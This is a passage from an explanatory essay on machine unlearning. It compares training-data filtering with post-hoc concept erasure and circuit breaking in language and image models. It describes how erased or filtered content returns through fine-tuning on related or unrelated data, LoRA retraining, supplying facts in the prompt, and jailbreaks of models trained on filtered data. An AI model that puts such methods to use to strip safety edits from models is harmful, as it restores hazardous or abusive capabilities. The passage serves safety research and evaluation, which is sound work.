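For a cleaner comparison, a developer would train two image models on the same data, except that pictures of the concept would be removed for one of them, the reference model. *Designing to Forget* had such a reference for CIFAR-10, where every picture has a label. For nudity, the developer would have to sort the pictures with a detector, whose mistakes would affect the reference model's training data.

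### Language models that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for text. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, using ordinary data for one and data without documents on a hazardous area of biology for the others. All the models had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered training data repeated some documents to replace those removed.

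The filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the data, and about 92% pass this way.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and decides which to remove.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of those in the main training phase.

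O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on the biology questions from WMDP, on which ELM had brought models' scores close to chance. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance, so scores on the standard test partly reflect skill at multiple choice. They used two stricter versions instead. One left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

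Circuit breaking, the method used for comparison, fine-tunes a finished model so that texts on the forbidden subject produce internal states at right angles to those they produced before. On ordinary questions, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on questions without answer options. Neither did much harm to general abilities.

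O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on 305 million tokens about the hazardous subject, which took up to 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted this training far better than the edited ones. According to earlier studies the paper cites, safeguards added to finished models usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions unchanged.

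A model trained on data filtered to remove hazardous knowledge can score about the same on a test of that knowledge as a model that still has most of it. The filtered model is a useful standard of comparison because it shows how a model without the knowledge responds to further training.

This protection is limited because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good training texts to be a bigger obstacle, since assembling WMDP's texts and questions cost more than $200,000. But nude images and Van Gogh's paintings are free and plentiful, so an image generator trained without them might relearn these concepts quickly.

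### What filtering did not prevent

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking helped because it interferes with how the model processes the subject, whatever the source of the information. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected the model better than either did alone, but the protection failed in every model they tested when further training was combined with the open-book format.

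Lu and colleagues saw something similar when edited image generators completed pictures that already contained part of the erased concept.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added the rewritten documents to the later part of training. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the subject and made the answers easier to guess.

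Toxicity is a harder case. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) each trained language models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. Even after safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues further tested Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

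O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily infer them. Toxicity requires no precise knowledge, and a model trained on ordinary arguments has learned how people express anger and which words hurt, which may be enough. Training on abuse may even help the model recognise and avoid it.

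This is a hypothesis based on separate experiments with different models and tests, but it fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. If it is right, training without the concept is a good standard for a body of facts but a poor one for toxicity or sycophancy. Visual concepts probably fall in between. Van Gogh's brushwork is so specific that a model trained only on other paintings would be unlikely to produce it, but a model could depict violence by combining ordinary people, knives and red paint.

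### Erased concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

An erased concept can also return to an image generator after training that does not involve that concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the edited models on other concepts of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities.

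The table gives results for five of the methods on version 1.4. Each cell shows the percentage of pictures that contained the erased content before and after the fine-tuning. The last column covers violence, hate, harassment and self-harm together. EraseDiff and SHS erase by training, as ESD does. MACE combines training with a direct calculation, and UCE uses only a calculation.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Violence, hate and similar |
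|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

A model that had never seen these celebrities would not learn their faces from pictures of other people, so the edited models must have kept most of what they needed to produce those faces. We can conclude this without training a reference model. The evidence is weakest for Iron Man, where the reported margins of error reach 17 percentage points.

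The three methods that work purely by training lost most of their effect on celebrities and objects. With ESD, the loss grew with the number of erased concepts. Perhaps a model that has to avoid 100 celebrities mostly learns to ignore celebrities' names in general, and training on other celebrities then reverses this. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, some came back within only 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures.

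UCE was the most robust method. Suriyakumar and colleagues think this is because it maps the target's name directly to a substitute in the cross-attention layers. Even when they fine-tuned those layers, little of the erased content came back. Learned embeddings easily recovered objects after UCE, so the method seems to block the name durably and leave everything else in place.

UCE's stability is also not reassuring for violence and hate. It left 64.9% of pictures unsafe before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had less erasure to undo. MACE did much better on violence and hate, as far as Q16 can measure them.

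Erased objects sometimes appeared in response to prompts for something else. After fine-tuning, a model with cars erased could draw a car when prompted for an aeroplane. A developer who tested only prompts for the erased objects would miss this.

### A mathematical explanation and its weakness

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a much simpler diffusion model. Consider a single direction in which pictures can vary. The noisy picture is

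xₜ = √α · x₀ + √(1 − α) · noise

where x₀ is the original value and α is close to 1 when there is little noise. The model predicts the noise as w · xₜ, and the paper counts the concept as erased when w = 0 in the concept's direction. It then proves that further training pushes w away from zero with a force of at least

2√(1 − α) · √γ

where γ measures how far the directions involved in the new training overlap with the concept's. On this account, any overlap at all brings some of the concept back.

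The definition of erasure is doubtful, however. If training continued until it had nothing left to gain, it would end at

w = √(1 − α) / ( αλ + 1 − α )

where λ is how much the new pictures vary in that direction. With α = 0.75, w is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 2 when λ = 0. In the second case, the pictures never vary in the concept's direction, so this is the value that a model trained without the concept would reach. It is also the furthest from zero. A rising w can therefore mean that the model is approaching the retrained reference, and the proof does not show that the concept has returned. The experiments are much better evidence for resurgence than the theorem is.

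### Deliberate retraining

A user who wants an erased concept back can train the model on it directly. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* tested this on six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Van Gogh's style erased. The original model generated 2,000 captioned pictures in the style, and each edited model trained on them with LoRA for 100 steps, using one picture per step.

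By the end, the style had returned in 81.5% to 98.5% of pictures after ESD, UCE and two other methods, and in all pictures after the paper's own method. Only AdvUnlearn kept most of its effect, with the style appearing in 27.5% of pictures. The result contradicts the claim in ESD's abstract about users who have the weights. The paper presents fast recovery as a possible advantage for developers who no longer need to erase a concept.

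It is unclear how much the edited models retained, because people routinely use LoRA to teach image generators styles that were not in their training data. A model trained without any Van Goghs might also have learned the style in 100 steps. To find out, a researcher would have to give such a model the same fine-tuning and compare how quickly the models learn the style, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text models.

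### Removing data and suppressing output

Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning research confuses two goals, removal and suppression. They define removal as eliminating the influence of particular training items, which in practice usually requires retraining. Removal in this sense is narrower than removing a concept. They define suppression as making unwanted output less likely, by editing the model or adding a filter around it. They argue that achieving one goal does not guarantee the other.

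Suppressing data in a model's outputs doesn't guarantee its removal, because the data can still shape the model's weights. If a company trained a model on someone's medical records without her consent, it may be breaking a law that requires it to delete them, even if the model never reveals them.

Removing information from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce it, because models generalise. A model trained without a particular phone number can still produce it after learning the format from other numbers. It might also infer a person's health from details in the prompt and the records of similar people. In the open-book test, the filtered models answered questions about material missing from their training data.

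Bogen and colleagues also warn against using a retrained model as proof in court. A company accused of copying an artist might train a second model without her pictures and show that it still produces something similar. They consider this argument wrong because other people's copies of her work may remain in the data. Comparing the two models is also difficult, since two models trained on the same data can produce noticeably different pictures. The same problem affects any comparison between an edited model and a single retrained one.

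Their distinction holds, but they accept that removing data may make similar output less likely, even without a guarantee. The effect has varied by concept. Filtering out hazardous biology brought some scores down to chance, which is a large practical benefit even though a prompt can supply the missing facts. Filtering out nudity roughly halved the detector's count, and filtering out toxicity sometimes made matters worse.

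### Where suppression is enough

The main reply to the distinction is that many people need only suppression. Bogen and colleagues largely agree, noting that the interested parties often want suppression and that courts may accept reasonable efforts with imperfect results. In a 2019 case about the right to be forgotten, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain search results in the relevant countries but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

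Suppression works best in a hosted service, where users send prompts to a company and never receive the model's weights. The company can combine an edited model with filters on prompts and generated images. Users can't retrain the model, feed it embeddings directly or switch off the filters. Someone may still find a prompt that gets through, but the company can then change the filter.

A hosted service can make use of the main weakness of filtered training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and give it the relevant documents only when a trusted user is asking.

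Even here, the company would need to retest the edit after every update, including with prompts that don't mention the erased concept. Companies often fine-tune their models to improve them or teach them new subjects, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that this can bring erased concepts back.

Suppression offers much less protection once a developer releases the weights. Users can remove any filters the developer adds, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. Anyone with a few example pictures can try to retrain the model. Filtering the training data would give more protection for specialised knowledge, but probably not for nudity, because the pictures needed to restore it are easy to find.

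Users can also restore erased content by accident. A small business might download a model advertised as safe, fine-tune it on its own pictures and find that the unwanted content has returned. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer or the business would then be responsible, but they don't answer the question. Before releasing the weights, the developer could at least fine-tune the model on several ordinary collections of pictures and check whether any erased content returns.
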